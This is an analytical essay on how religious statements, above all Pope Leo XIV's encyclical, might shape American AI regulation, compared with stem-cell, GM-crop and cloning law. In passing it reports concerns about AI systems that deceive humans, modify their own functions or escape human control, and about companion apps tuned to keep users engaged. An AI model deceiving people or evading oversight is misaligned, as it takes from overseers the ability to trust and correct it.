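Leo also holds that technology is "never neutral". If designers have tuned a companion app to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, for example, it will do so even when the user has the best intentions. Punishing misuse would then not be enough, and governments would have a reason to regulate design and business models too. Many Americans may need persuading that harm depends on more than the user's intentions, since about half of those in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

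The encyclical's most striking demand is that people "disarm" AI. The word applies most directly to weapons, and more loosely to AI as a means of domination in contests between companies or states. It can't mean switching AI off, because in his own commentary Leo adds that disarming is not enough and "we must also build". He also tells readers not to fear AI, as long as they keep asking what it does to human beings. (Nehemiah is a slightly awkward model for disarmament, since his builders carried weapons while they worked.)

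Leo writes elsewhere that AI "does not feel joy or pain" and has no inner knowledge of love, work, friendship or responsibility. This supports the dignity argument that people should not have to submit to the judgement of something that can't understand what is at stake for them. It also makes it hard to complain that engineers have taken over God's role as a maker of minds. Good evidence that some AI systems have feelings would weaken this part of his argument, but not his concerns about power and work.

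The argument seems to rest mostly on those concerns. A scholar at the Catholic University of America who compared the encyclical with a survey of nearly 5,000 Americans highlighted the encyclical's concern that AI development is concentrating power in ways that threaten freedom and the common good. He also listed idolatry and loneliness among its themes. People who objected to AI as unnatural would make different demands, because fair wages and shared control would not make it more natural.

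*Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic policy experts expect the encyclical to help bring about rules on children's online safety and protections for workers. These measures would not stop anyone from building more powerful AI.

### What the Vatican had already said

Many of these ideas appeared in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. It has less authority than an encyclical and covers the nature of intelligence at greater length. The departments argue that AI imitates some products of human intelligence, whereas human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth.

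The note also warns that AI can deskill workers and put them under automated surveillance, and that a few companies hold too much of the power over AI. It says that passing off an AI as a person is wrong, and gravely wrong when the purpose is fraud. It repeats Francis's call for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control. This is the clearest demand for a prohibition in either document's tradition, and it rests on the claim that only humans can make a moral judgement about taking a life.

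Public Square Magazine's *Why AI Ethics Needs Religious Wisdom* (2026) quotes a Vatican passage on how AI fits into God's plan. In it, the Vatican says that technical work is never neutral and expresses human creativity, which Catholic teaching regards as a way of cooperating with God. A Catholic who accepts this can't object to AI simply because humans made it.

The note invokes God's authority mainly in a warning about idolatry. It says AI is more tempting than the idols of the Old Testament, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI can speak, or seem to. The warning concerns the people who use AI and what they expect of it. Legislators could stop companies from selling a chatbot as a prophet, but they could hardly ban idolatry itself.

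### Evangelicals and Latter-day Saints

The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019, well before ChatGPT. Its 12 articles cover subjects including medicine, work, sex and war. The signatories accept AI as a tool but reject giving it moral responsibility in war or the authority to govern. They expect AI to surpass many human abilities but don't see this as a challenge to God, because they believe that only he can create life, however far AI advances.

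These Baptists, much like Vinay Samuel, believe that humans cannot "play God" by making a living machine. The practical danger they see is that people will give a machine a status or authority that belongs to humans. In 2023 the Convention passed a resolution asking government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care, but did not propose a particular law.

Other evangelicals have gone further. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two pastors with ties to President Trump, sent him an open letter about AI. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* quotes the letter's central sentence, which calls for the rapid development of tools that cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The article compares such a machine to Frankenstein's monster and calls for development to stop before the machine gets loose.

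Moore and Rodriguez object to machines that nobody knows how to control. A convincing method of control would remove this objection, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a superhuman mind usurps God's place. Moore also signed an October 2025 statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. So did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Both signed as individuals, not on behalf of a church.

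The president of the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many American denominations, is more optimistic. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) writes of "transformational opportunities" and argues that people must shape AI before it shapes them. In October 2025, he joined leaders of several faiths at the Vatican to sign a statement of five principles, beginning with accuracy and transparency.

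Religious leaders put accuracy first, and they have a particular interest in it because many people now ask chatbots what a religion teaches. Deseret News (2026) refers to a plan to test the "moral compass" of AI programs, which an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints presented in Vatican City. Such a test could put pressure on companies without any new law. The Church's own 2024 principles on AI mostly cover how its employees and leaders should use it, and they stress openness, privacy and human accountability.

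The Seventh-day Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* argues that religious groups can't leave AI to computer scientists, because AI raises the questions of what is special about humans and how to protect it. That is a reason to listen to churches, but it doesn't establish which restrictions legislators should adopt.

### Judaism, Islam and Asian religions

The broadest religious statement is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Jewish and Muslim representatives, including members of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed it in 2023. Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders joined at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024. The signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also support new regulation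 for technologies that pose a greater risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

Two large technology companies signed the Rome Call on its first day, which suggests that it demanded little of them. A text that Jewish leaders, Buddhist leaders and Microsoft can all accept has to leave out whatever they disagree about, including what a mind is and whether a god made it. The Rome Call is good evidence that leaders of many faiths want AI under human control, but a poor guide to what each religion teaches about AI, especially since Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism have no single leader who could speak for all their followers.

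### Who wants a ban?

The table compares the main requests in these statements.

| Who | Main request | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Benanti and Moore, as signatories in 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Conditional ban |
| Moore and Rodriguez | Rapid progress on useful tools, but no uncontrollable smarter-than-human machines | Ban on one kind of AI |
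| *Antiqua et Nova* | No weapons that kill without human control | Ban on one use |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | "Disarm" AI and build it to serve people | Rules, which Catholic experts expect on child safety and work |
| Rome Call | Regulation of higher-risk technologies such as facial recognition | Rules on particular uses |
| Southern Baptist Convention | Human authority and careful regulation | Prudence, with rules left open |
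| Kim and the multifaith group | Five ethical principles | Prudence |
| Latter-day Saints | Principles for the Church's own use, and tests of AI programs | Prudence |

These main requests don't include a general slowdown, although it was the most popular of the four options in the Quinnipiac poll. This may be because the leaders mostly distinguish between AI systems by what they do and who controls them, while a slowdown would apply equally to a cancer detector and an autonomous weapon.

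Religious leaders also rarely ask for a ban on conscious AI, which Americans who are more religious are likelier to support. Leaders who believe that no machine can be conscious have little reason to ask for one. The difference shows why church statements can't replace a survey of believers. Clergy and theologians write the statements, often taking care not to condemn science, and ordinary believers may hold a blunter view. Similarly, the leaders who warned President Carter about playing God in 1980 asked for oversight of genetic engineering rather than a ban.

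### AI and the end times

Some preachers interpret AI through biblical prophecy, usually the Book of Revelation. In Revelation, a beast rules the world, an image of the beast comes to life and speaks, and nobody may buy or sell without the beast's mark. Earlier preachers identified the mark with barcodes and microchips. AI arguably fits the prophecy better than a barcode does, because it can speak as well as process payments.

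People who see AI as a fulfillment of end-times prophecy don't necessarily want governments to stop it. Those who think the prophecy will come true whatever Congress does may consider repentance more useful than regulation. Others may fear the regulator more than AI, because an international body with the power to halt AI somewhat resembles the beast's world government. The technology investor Peter Thiel made a similar argument in lectures in 2025, suggesting that the Antichrist might gain power by promising to protect people from dangerous technology.

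Polling on climate change offers some evidence. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of American adults believed they were living in the end times, and 51% of that group thought climate change was an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who didn't believe the end times had come. Politics probably explains some of that gap, and AI may be different because believers can see it as part of the prophecy itself. Still, a pastor who calls AI satanic may not increase support for an AI law.

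### Believers who welcome AI

Religious groups also build AI. Longbeard, a company run by Matthew Sanders, has developed Magisterium AI, a program that uses Catholic documents to answer questions. According to Deseret News, the company buys religious books from the Vatican and scans them. Sanders wants to include everything the Church has ever said. The program is compatible with Leo's encyclical if people use it to look up Church teaching, but less so if they begin to treat it as a priest.

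Some believers already seem to disagree with their leaders about AI. Religion Unplugged's *Chatbots And The Soul* reports a poll by the Barna Group, a Christian research firm, in which 34% of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. The figure was 30% among all adults and 44% among millennials. Clergy were far more sceptical, although they also have a professional stake in the answer.

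### What happened after *Laudato Si'*

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical that presented climate change and other environmental damage as moral issues. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after its release and found no general rise in concern about climate change (*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, 2016). Political differences were larger among people who had heard of the encyclical. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than liberals who hadn't, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than conservatives who hadn't.

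Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change left conservative Catholics torn between their pope and their political side. Many seem to have resolved the conflict by trusting the pope less, since those who knew about the encyclical rated him as less credible on climate change than did those who hadn't heard of it. A religious framing could therefore fail to persuade the people it was meant to reach, and also weaken the messenger's authority.

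But Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people to hear about the encyclical. Conservatives who follow the news closely are more likely to have heard both about it and about conservative commentators disputing climate science, so some of the larger gap may have existed before the encyclical. The finding that average concern did not rise is more reliable, although the second survey came too early to detect an effect that took months of sermons to develop.

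Asheley Landrum and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters* (2017), arguing that people judged the encyclical's message partly by what they already believed, which groups they belonged to and how credible they found Francis.

Other research offers more evidence that a pope can influence opinion. Edward Maibach and colleagues interviewed the same Americans in spring and autumn 2015 for *The Francis Effect*, and 17% of respondents and 35% of Catholics reported that Francis had influenced their views on global warming. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and Francis had also toured the United States that September. In a later experiment, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues showed some Americans a photograph of Francis before asking about climate change, and those people were more likely to see it as a moral issue.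 This is better evidence of cause, but people can see climate change as a moral issue without supporting a law to address it.

Most people may never have heard the message. Most American Catholics were unaware of *Laudato Si'*, according to a Catholic Review report on a survey by the Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate, a Catholic research centre. Only 11% said they knew well what environmental justice was, and a quarter had never heard the term.

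Low awareness puts a tight limit on any effect. Suppose a third of Catholics hear about an encyclical on AI, and it persuades one in ten of those who do to support a restriction they had opposed. Catholics are about a fifth of American adults, so national support would rise by:

0.33 × 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Ordinary polls could not detect a change that small, even though the encyclical would have changed the minds of well over a million people.

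### Has *Magnifica Humanitas* changed any minds?

There seems to be no published poll on how many people have heard of Leo's encyclical, and no experiment on its effect. It did spread widely online. WTTW News' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* describes an Instagram video, with more than 3 million views, of two friends discussing printed pages of it over margaritas, though many viewers may have watched for entertainment rather than out of interest in the encyclical.

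Polls from before and after publication show no sign of a surge in concern. On 9–11 May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. On 29 May–1 June, just after the encyclical came out, 65% said it was advancing too quickly. The later poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, and if the earlier one was similar, the margin on the difference is:

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points

The six-point fall is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the two questions were not identical, and Leo is unlikely to have made Americans less worried. He probably had no large immediate effect on their answers.

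The later poll (Economist/YouGov, 2026) also included two statements from Leo, without naming him. It found that 83% of respondents agreed that AI has no feelings or inner understanding, including 59% who strongly agreed. Sixty-one percent agreed and 22% disagreed that we can embrace AI to relieve suffering so long as we don't abandon our capacity for relationship and love. The disagreement is hard to interpret because it could come from people who reject AI under any conditions or from people who see no need for conditions.

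As with the pope's statement in Toscano and Stone's survey, agreement doesn't show that people want a restriction or that Leo persuaded them. ACS Technologies' *New Research from the American Beliefs Study* (2026) suggests that many Catholics already held similar views in March, two months before he published his encyclical. However, ACS Technologies sells software to churches, and only about 315 of its 1,500 respondents were Catholic.

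YouGov found that people who liked Leo and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates, and inferred that his ideas on AI are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy. That is probably true of the ideas, but the research on *Laudato Si'* suggests that people react to the pope as well as the message, so some of the agreement could disappear when his name is attached to the statements.

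Leo does have advantages as a messenger. In the same poll, 55% of Americans viewed him favourably and 23% unfavourably. Hertzler-McCain (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 84% of Catholics who lean Democratic and 72% of those who lean Republican approve of him, although the gap is growing. His public dispute with President Trump could widen it further. According to Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026), 51% of US Catholics think Trump has been too critical of Leo, while 19% think Leo has been too critical of the Trump administration.

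AI is also less partisan than climate change was in 2015. In the YouGov poll after the encyclical, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, so a Republican Catholic who agrees with Leo on this isn't breaking with his party. The backlash against Francis may therefore not predict how Leo will fare, unless people come to see AI restrictions as a cause of the pope's left-wing admirers.

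A pollster could test this cheaply by showing Leo's name to a random half of respondents. With the 1,604 people in the YouGov poll, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 7 points. Among Catholics alone it would be about 16 points, so the test could miss even a large effect on them.

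## How did moral objections shape biotechnology law, and is AI politics similar?

An encyclical that persuades few people could still influence the law, because legislators respond to organized groups and to their own procedures as well as to polls. In biotechnology, moral objections helped produce limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in the United States, national bans on growing GM crops in the European Union (EU) and widespread bans on human cloning. American AI politics resembles these cases in some ways. For example, religious conservatives and progressives have campaigned together to protect state AI laws. But the sponsors of the best-known federal bills publicly justify them mostly by citing catastrophic risk, and barely mention religion.

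### Stem cells: a limit on federal money

Catholic bishops and anti-abortion groups opposed embryonic stem cell research because they believed that no medical benefit could justify destroying an embryo.

Opponents of embryonic stem cell research won their first legal restriction before anyone had isolated the human cells. In 1994, advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, recommended funding some embryo research. Republicans won control of Congress that November, and two of them, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, later attached a ban to a spending bill. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, which became law in January 1996, forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos but leaves privately funded research legal. Congress must renew it each year and has kept doing so.

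In 1998 scientists used private money to isolate human embryonic stem cells. Government lawyers then concluded that the cells were not embryos, so the NIH could pay for research on them as long as someone else had paid to destroy the embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited this funding to cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made". He said there were more than 60, but only about 20 proved usable.

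Congress voted to loosen this limit in 2006, and Bush responded with the first veto of his presidency. The House then voted 235 to 193 to override him, which requires two-thirds of those voting:

2/3 × 428 ≈ 286 votes

Supporters of the research had a majority of 42 but were 51 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. Bush vetoed a similar bill in 2007. President Obama lifted the 2001 limit in March 2009, but the Dickey–Wicker amendment still stops the NIH from paying for the step that destroys an embryo.

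By the mid-2000s most polls found majorities in favour of the research, so public opinion doesn't explain this outcome. Organized opponents kept the issue on the political agenda, and the annual spending bill and the presidential veto let their minority position prevail. The restriction was still narrower than they wanted. In 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, so some of the work moved to other funders.

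*Framing Science* (2003), by Matthew Nisbet, Dominique Brossard and Adrianne Kroepsch, traced coverage of stem cell research in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1975 to 2001. Coverage was light and fairly technical while scientists and expert panels handled the subject. It soared in 2001, when the issue reached Congress and the president had to make a decision. Reporters then wrote much more about ethics and political conflict, although the moral argument was already decades old. Moral framing in the press therefore seems to have followed political events at least as much as it drove them, though a study of two newspapers can't show what their readers thought.

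In 2007 Nisbet and the journalist Chris Mooney described how patient groups emphasized cures and economic competitiveness, while opponents accused scientists of playing God and destroying human life. Public support for funding rose between 2001 and 2005, so the playing God objection was losing ground with the public while the restriction it supported stayed in force.

### GM crops: from a moratorium to opt-outs

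The first American shipments of genetically modified soya reached Europe in 1996, months after British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. The disease had led many Europeans to doubt official assurances about food, although it was unrelated to genetic engineering.

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM crops alongside small farmers and consumer groups. About 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition in 1997, and British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. Campaigners called the products unnatural, but they also warned about health, wildlife and the power of seed companies. Churches were much less prominent than in the stem cell debate.

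In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. They could impose this moratorium without a law because approval normally required a large weighted majority of member states, so a minority could withhold it. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

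The 2003 labelling rules cover oil pressed from GM soya even when no laboratory could tell it from ordinary oil. Rozin's travellers judged spring water the same way, by what someone had done to it rather than by what was in it.

Even with labels, governments remained deadlocked over each new genetically modified crop, so in 2015 the EU passed a directive that let each of them restrict or ban cultivation on its own territory. A government need not show that the crop is dangerous, but it may not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. It can cite land use, farming policy, social and economic effects, and several other grounds. The directive does not list morality by name. Moral objections could fall under "public policy", which is listed, but a government can't rely on that ground alone.

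Seventeen countries opted out completely within months, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. Spain, which grows most of Europe's GM maize, kept planting it. The directive passed partly because governments that objected could refuse the crops at home, while the others could hope for faster approvals.

European countries that banned GM crops kept importing large quantities of GM soya to feed their animals. Someone who thinks genetic engineering is wrong in itself should object to the imports as well as the crops. But few farmers wanted to grow GM crops, while many depended on the cheap feed, so a government that had to satisfy farmers had reason to ban the crops and allow the imports. Public opposition and organized campaigns put pressure on governments, but voting rules and farming interests did much to determine what form the restrictions took.

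### Reproductive cloning: a ban that cost almost nothing

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans within days. That June his bioethics commission recommended a legal ban on creating a child this way, mainly because the procedure would endanger the child. The commission wanted the ban to expire after three to five years so that Congress could reconsider it. Other critics wanted a permanent ban, arguing that cloning would turn children into designed products even if the procedure became safe.

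The UN agency UNESCO declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity in November 1997, and the Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998. In Britain, an anti-abortion group persuaded a court in November 2001 that existing law did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament responded less than three weeks later by banning their placement in a woman's womb. Dozens of countries now have similar laws.

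In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans called cloning humans morally wrong. Almost every member of Congress opposed cloning to produce a baby, yet the United States still has no federal ban, because supporters of a ban disagreed about whether it should also cover cloning embryos to obtain stem cells. The House voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban both uses, while many senators wanted to ban only cloning to produce a baby. Neither side would accept the other's bill, so neither became law. A campaign for a UN treaty broke down over the same question and ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration.

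The coalition was broad, though it didn't last. In 2002 the activist Jeremy Rifkin gathered dozens of progressives behind a cloning ban that religious conservatives also supported. Some of the progressives had objections that didn't depend on believing an embryo is a person. They feared that companies would pay poor women for their eggs, or that cloning would lead to a market in designed children.

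Cloning was also unusually easy to ban. There was no industry to lobby for it, no workers who would lose their jobs and no patients waiting for a cloned child, apart from a few infertile couples. Nearly unanimous disapproval and the absence of a powerful group that stood to lose from a ban probably both mattered, but we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

### What moral objections are good at

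Each of these rules covers a specific practice, such as destroying an embryo with federal money, planting a GM crop or implanting a cloned embryo, so an inspector can check whether someone has done it without measuring any harm. This suits people who think the practice itself is wrong. Moral convictions of this kind, such as the belief that cloning violates human dignity, do not help anyone set numerical limits, such as how much pesticide may remain on an apple.

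Rules that name specific practices also suit coalitions, because people can support the same rule for incompatible reasons. But these differences start to matter as soon as someone proposes extending or relaxing the rule, as the American cloning bills showed.

These three cases make moral objections look more influential than they are, because all three ended in restrictions. Critics of IVF also accused doctors of playing God, but the United States never banned it. Objections to GM food also led to only a weak American law. Although nearly half of Scott and colleagues' respondents wanted an outright ban, the law requires only disclosure. A stricter Vermont law required plain labels on GM food from 1 July 2016, but before the end of that month Congress replaced it with a national standard that let companies put the information behind a scannable code.

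### The alliance to protect state AI laws

Nine years later, Congress considered overriding state laws on AI as well, this time without a national standard to replace them. A budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have blocked, or "preempted," state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate version would have let states regulate AI if they gave up certain federal funds for broadband and AI.

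On 23 June, the Logos & Sofia coalition of faith leaders (2025) urged Congress to remove the provision. The letter's signers included an imam, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the heads of Latino evangelical and Mormon women's groups. They called AI "both a human and moral question", but most of their argument was secular. They wrote that the people closest to a community often know best what it needs, that the founders meant states to share power, and that tying broadband money to compliance was coercion. They wanted states to remain free to protect children, victims of fake pornography, and workers managed by algorithms.

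The most distinctly religious argument appears in a separate statement, the National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that people, not machines, are made in God's image and that technology must serve their "sacred dignity". This idea gives believers a reason to care about AI policy, but it takes the federalism argument to establish whether Washington or the states should make the rules.

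Progressive groups wanted the same result for other reasons. Demand Progress (2025) warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and never have to answer to lawmakers or the public. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* listed laws at risk, including a Utah rule against advertising to users of mental health chatbots. It also reported a poll of 763 voters in which 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. More Trump voters opposed it than supported it. The Institute was campaigning against the moratorium, but its poll question was reasonably neutral.

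The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* reports that 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, including many rabbis and the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill too, and President Trump then tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order.

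The idea of overriding state AI laws weakened further in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated in June, which would have overridden state laws for three years rather than ten. By 4 December, three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Technology companies have kept pressing for a single national rulebook, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the companies lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut.

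This alliance is as mixed as the one against cloning, but its members don't have to agree on what to forbid. They only have to agree that states should be allowed to forbid things, so Utah and California can pass different rules to suit their voters. The EU's 2015 directive settled the GM dispute in a similar way. But GM maize mostly stays where farmers plant it, while a model that a company trains in Texas is available in Vermont the same day. One state can therefore do little about superintelligence, though it can regulate a therapy chatbot that a company offers to its residents.

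Faith leaders probably did not decide the 2025 vote. Even if ten senators opposed the moratorium only because faith leaders persuaded them, it would still have lost 89 to 11 without that persuasion. The opposition also included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, whom the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes at length. Governors and attorneys general had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers. Faith leaders may have mattered earlier, by making it respectable for conservatives to oppose a Republican bill, but a final vote count can't show that.

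### What else have religious groups lobbied for?

Religious groups had begun writing to Congress about AI before the preemption fight. The Southern Baptists' policy arm, ERLC (2023), asked members of Congress to write policies that affirm the "God-given dignity and worth of human beings". In June 2025 several Catholic bishops sent congressional leaders a letter on subjects ranging from family life and labour to warfare and energy, according to *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*, from the bishops' national conference (USCCB). *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that the bishops set up a task force in September 2026 and have been meeting technology leaders and engaging lawmakers.

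The Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, tried to turn the pope's encyclical into suggestions for legislation. Their conference for Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders on 2 June 2026. It also planned to meet with members of Congress and to send "action alerts" asking Jesuit supporters to contact those members. Chris Kellerman, who wrote the letter, told the magazine America that the Church must avoid both technical prescriptions beyond its expertise and principles too vague to use. As an example of the right level of detail, he gave the pope's advice to protect children by setting age limits on platforms.

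An age limit is a categorical rule about a specific practice, so a priest can defend it without knowing how a language model works. Catholic teaching offers little guidance on how many tests a developer should run before releasing a model. Kellerman's advice fits the pattern from biotechnology, although a religious group could still support technical rules and leave the details to experts.

Some religious allies of the AI safety movement have also asked for less than it wants. In 2025, the evangelical pastors Moore and Rodriguez sent President Trump a letter, which representatives of the Future of Life Institute gave to journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The pastors warned about uncontrollable machines but also assured Trump that America must win the AI race and that "there is no alternative", so a president could agree with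 them fully and still refuse to slow AI development.

The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* argues that the encyclical gives legislators a moral vocabulary, but notes that it has no legal force outside the Church. If legislators were using that vocabulary, it should appear in their arguments for their bills.

### The bills before Congress

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. This is the bill that 68% of likely voters supported in the poll Common Dreams reported. The other three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models.

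| Proposal | Sponsors | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new department sets safety rules |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | A licence before a developer releases an advanced model |
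| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties |

Sanders publicly argues for the ban in terms of control. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that he asked whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he also warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of dangers to democracy and the financial system. Casar expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs and said the bill would not pause all AI. Neither account of the launch includes a religious argument or endorsement.

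The endorsements that the sponsors did publicize came from employees of AI companies and other experts. In the biotechnology debates, scientists mostly defended their work against outsiders who accused them of playing God, whereas some of the accusers in the AI debate work in the AI labs. A safety researcher at OpenAI said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This is close to a secular version of the objection that playing God is hubris.

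The FRONTIER Act's original sponsors were even further from condemning AI on moral grounds. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican, promising protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and continued American leadership. His July version would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A bill about audits and incident reports needs the cooperation of people who want AI to succeed, so a sponsor has little reason to call AI immoral.

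A ban on superintelligence looks more like the ban on cloning, since it would forbid one thing completely and permanently. But it would also need technical standards, because a violation would be harder to identify than the implanting of a cloned embryo. The Sanders/Casar bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Someone would have to test for these abilities, preferably before such a system exists. The bill therefore also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Existing chatbots can arguably deceive humans already, so a regulator would have to decide how much deception to allow.

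Superintelligence also differs from cloning because powerful companies want to build it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti notes, despite the favourable poll. Opponents could not rely on cutting off federal money, as the Dickey–Wicker amendment did, because private investors pay for most frontier AI.

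Sanders's choice of allies recalls the cloning debate. On 15 September he and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both took part in the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event that aimed to press Congress to act faster, according to Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) describes the shared goal as putting "humans first". The slogan is moral, and vague enough to suit both a socialist who distrusts billionaires and a nationalist who distrusts global elites. If the cloning debate is a guide, such a coalition will hold until its members have to decide exactly what to forbid.

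### Companions, therapists and weapons

Narrower AI rules resemble the biotechnology cases more closely, and some have passed. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, although human therapists may still use it for paperwork. The ban is categorical and applies even if a chatbot would do the job well. But the law's supporters talked about unqualified advice and patient safety. The state's social workers' association backed it, and therapists also have a professional interest in keeping out cheap competition. Voters who believe that only a human should console another human would welcome the law, but nobody had to make that argument to pass it.

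California allows companion chatbots but sets conditions on them. Since January 2026, companies have had to make clear that users are talking to a machine, follow a procedure when someone mentions suicide, and remind children to take breaks. Legislators justified the law by pointing to the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Christian, and Richard Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat, proposed a federal ban on AI companions for minors.

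The politics of AI companions differ for children and adults. Eriksson and colleagues found that most Americans disapprove of romance with a robot, but legislators have focused on children and on disclosure, leaving adults free to have romantic relationships with software. Moral disapproval alone has apparently not been enough to restrict what adults do in private.

The moral principle is most explicit in the case of weapons. Religious groups and human rights organizations have worked together for more than a decade to ban weapons that select and attack people without human control. António Guterres, as UN secretary-general, called such weapons "morally repugnant" and asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but its resolutions are not binding. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human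 judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the cloning ban, the agreement concerned a practice that almost everyone condemns and that neither government wanted to adopt. Where armies see an advantage in autonomous weapons, moral arguments have so far won votes and statements more easily than binding limits.

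### Do jobs, children and electricity bills matter more?

Most of what politicians say about AI is unrelated to religion. When state attorneys general of both parties opposed blocking state AI regulation in November 2025, they cited scams, chatbots that feed delusions and AI tools that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports a later appeal based on national security and infrastructure. That same month, the only action Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a weak measure on the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

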